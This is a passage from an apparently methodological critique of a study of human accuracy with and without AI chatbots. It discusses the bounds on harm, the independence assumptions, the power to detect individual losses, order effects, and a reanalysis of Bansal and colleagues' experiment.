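Suppose a person has a 50% chance of answering a type of question correctly alone and a 70% chance with AI. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of being harmed, meaning right alone but wrong with AI, is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, but the usual limits allow anything from 0 to 30%. Independent draws would also produce switches in both directions if the AI had no effect, as with the radiologists' repeated readings.

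Statisticians have used this assumption before. *Assessing the Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with a Latent Variable* (2016) assumes that a person's two outcomes are independent given measured traits and one unmeasured trait, and proves that this identifies the shares helped and harmed in certain models. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) warns that independence may be implausible even among people with the same measured traits, and recommends repeating the analysis under a wide range of assumed relationships between the two outcomes. Wu and colleagues prove that, for outcomes that are either right or wrong, the share harmed is identified only if the correlation between the two outcomes is also identified.

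Independence is doubtful for these questions because two people with the same general ability in physics may differ in whether they remember how a pulley works. The one who remembers will probably get the pulley question right both with and without AI. This makes switches in both directions rarer than they would be under independence. If such knowledge is the main thing the model leaves out, 8.6% and 12.3% are better read as upper limits on harm than as estimates of it.

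The answer-first group allows a rough check, because its switches are real:

| | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, answer-first group, both chatbots | 10% | 54% |
| Simulated, GPT-4o | 14% to 16% | 68% to 72% |
| Simulated, Llama-3.1-8B | 20% to 22% | 59% to 62% |

The simulated ranges cover people of low, medium and high solo ability. Real participants switched from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, less often than in the simulations. People whose provisional answer was right finished with a right answer 90% of the time, compared with 54% for those whose provisional answer was wrong. This 36-point gap is about twice as large as the simulated one. Particular knowledge could explain the difference, and so could people's reluctance to change an answer they had already given. Only the first explanation would mean that the simulation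 also overstates harm in the direct group, and the two cannot be distinguished with these data.

### Why no user showed a credible loss

Riedl and Weidmann report that none of the 667 users showed a "credibly negative" expected gain, meaning one with a 95% interval entirely below zero. In their appendix, they conclude that gains offset losses "at the level of every individual user". That conclusion does not follow, because the experiment had almost no chance of detecting a user who does worse with AI.

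Take someone who is right 80% of the time alone and 60% of the time with AI. With three answers alone and nine with AI, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/3 + 0.6 × 0.4/9) = 0.28

The person's true loss is 20 percentage points, but the observed loss would have to exceed about 55 points to be distinguishable from zero. That would require getting all three questions right alone and no more than four out of nine right with AI. Partial pooling makes a credible loss even harder to find, because it pulls each person's estimate toward a clearly positive average gain. With about 50 answers in each condition, an experiment would detect a 20-point loss more often than not.

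The paper's estimates of individuals' solo ability are imprecise. Their typical error is 0.91, which is larger than the 0.85 standard deviation of ability across people. For someone with an estimated 50% chance of answering a question correctly, an error of that size would change the chance to 29% or 71%.

Other results in the paper imply that some people do worse with the chatbot. On questions that Riedl and Weidmann classify as solvable by the AI, the average gain is 1.40 on the model's scale, with a standard deviation of 1.08. If gains follow a bell curve, about 10% of people have a negative gain. On the remaining questions, the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.88, so about 18% would have a negative gain under the same assumption. These shares depend on the assumed curve, but they are much more informative than the count of zero.

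On the moral questions, people assigned to Llama may even have done worse on average with the chatbot than alone. They were right 79% of the time alone, compared with 72% with the chatbot in the direct group and 74% in the answer-first group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Riedl and Weidmann write that "we make no claims about individual users" because three solo answers give so little precision. They are right to avoid such claims. Their results about the average gain, the spread of ability and the correlation use data from all 667 people together and do not require an accurate estimate for any one person.

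### Order and fatigue

Everyone answered the first three questions alone before using the chatbot, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. A fixed order is a common weakness. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people judged four health claims with AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell by 19 points in one group and 28 in another, but because the unaided claims always came last, the paper does not attribute these falls to losing the AI.

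To check for such effects, Riedl and Weidmann treated the provisional answers as a second unaided phase. These answers were slightly less accurate than the first three, a drop they interpret as fatigue. If fatigue also lowered accuracy with the chatbot, the main analysis slightly understates the benefit of AI.

Participants gave a provisional answer to each question and then used the chatbot on it before moving to the next, which weakens the check. The lower accuracy could come from fatigue, less effort before help arrived, or growing dependence on the chatbot. Only fatigue would clearly suggest that the main estimate is too low. Having half the participants start with the chatbot would balance practice and fatigue between the two conditions, but using AI first could affect their later unaided answers.

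### When each person works under only one condition

Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. 283 people answered questions alone, and 1,338 others saw an AI's answer and explanation before responding but could not chat with it. Because nobody worked in both conditions, Riedl and Weidmann could not estimate how a person's solo ability relates to their ability with AI, so they did not apply their two-ability model to these data.

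They could still study the people who had AI by comparing each person's accuracy when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. People who defer to the AI do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. On two of the three tasks, people differed almost as much in how far they deferred as in their overall judgment. Someone's accuracy with AI would therefore change if the AI made more or fewer mistakes.

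Separating the questions in this way also shows that the AI caused some harm. On the logical-reasoning task, the AI was right on 65% of questions, and on those, people with its advice scored 24.7 points higher than people working alone. On the other 35%, they scored 14.2 points lower. As with the specialists and generalists, the lower limit on harm is above zero because the average effects go in opposite directions. The AI must have turned a right answer into a wrong one in at least 0.35 × 14.2, or about 5%, of all cases, even though it raised overall accuracy by 11 points. This minimum is subject to sampling error but doesn't depend on any assumption about how a person's two answers are related.
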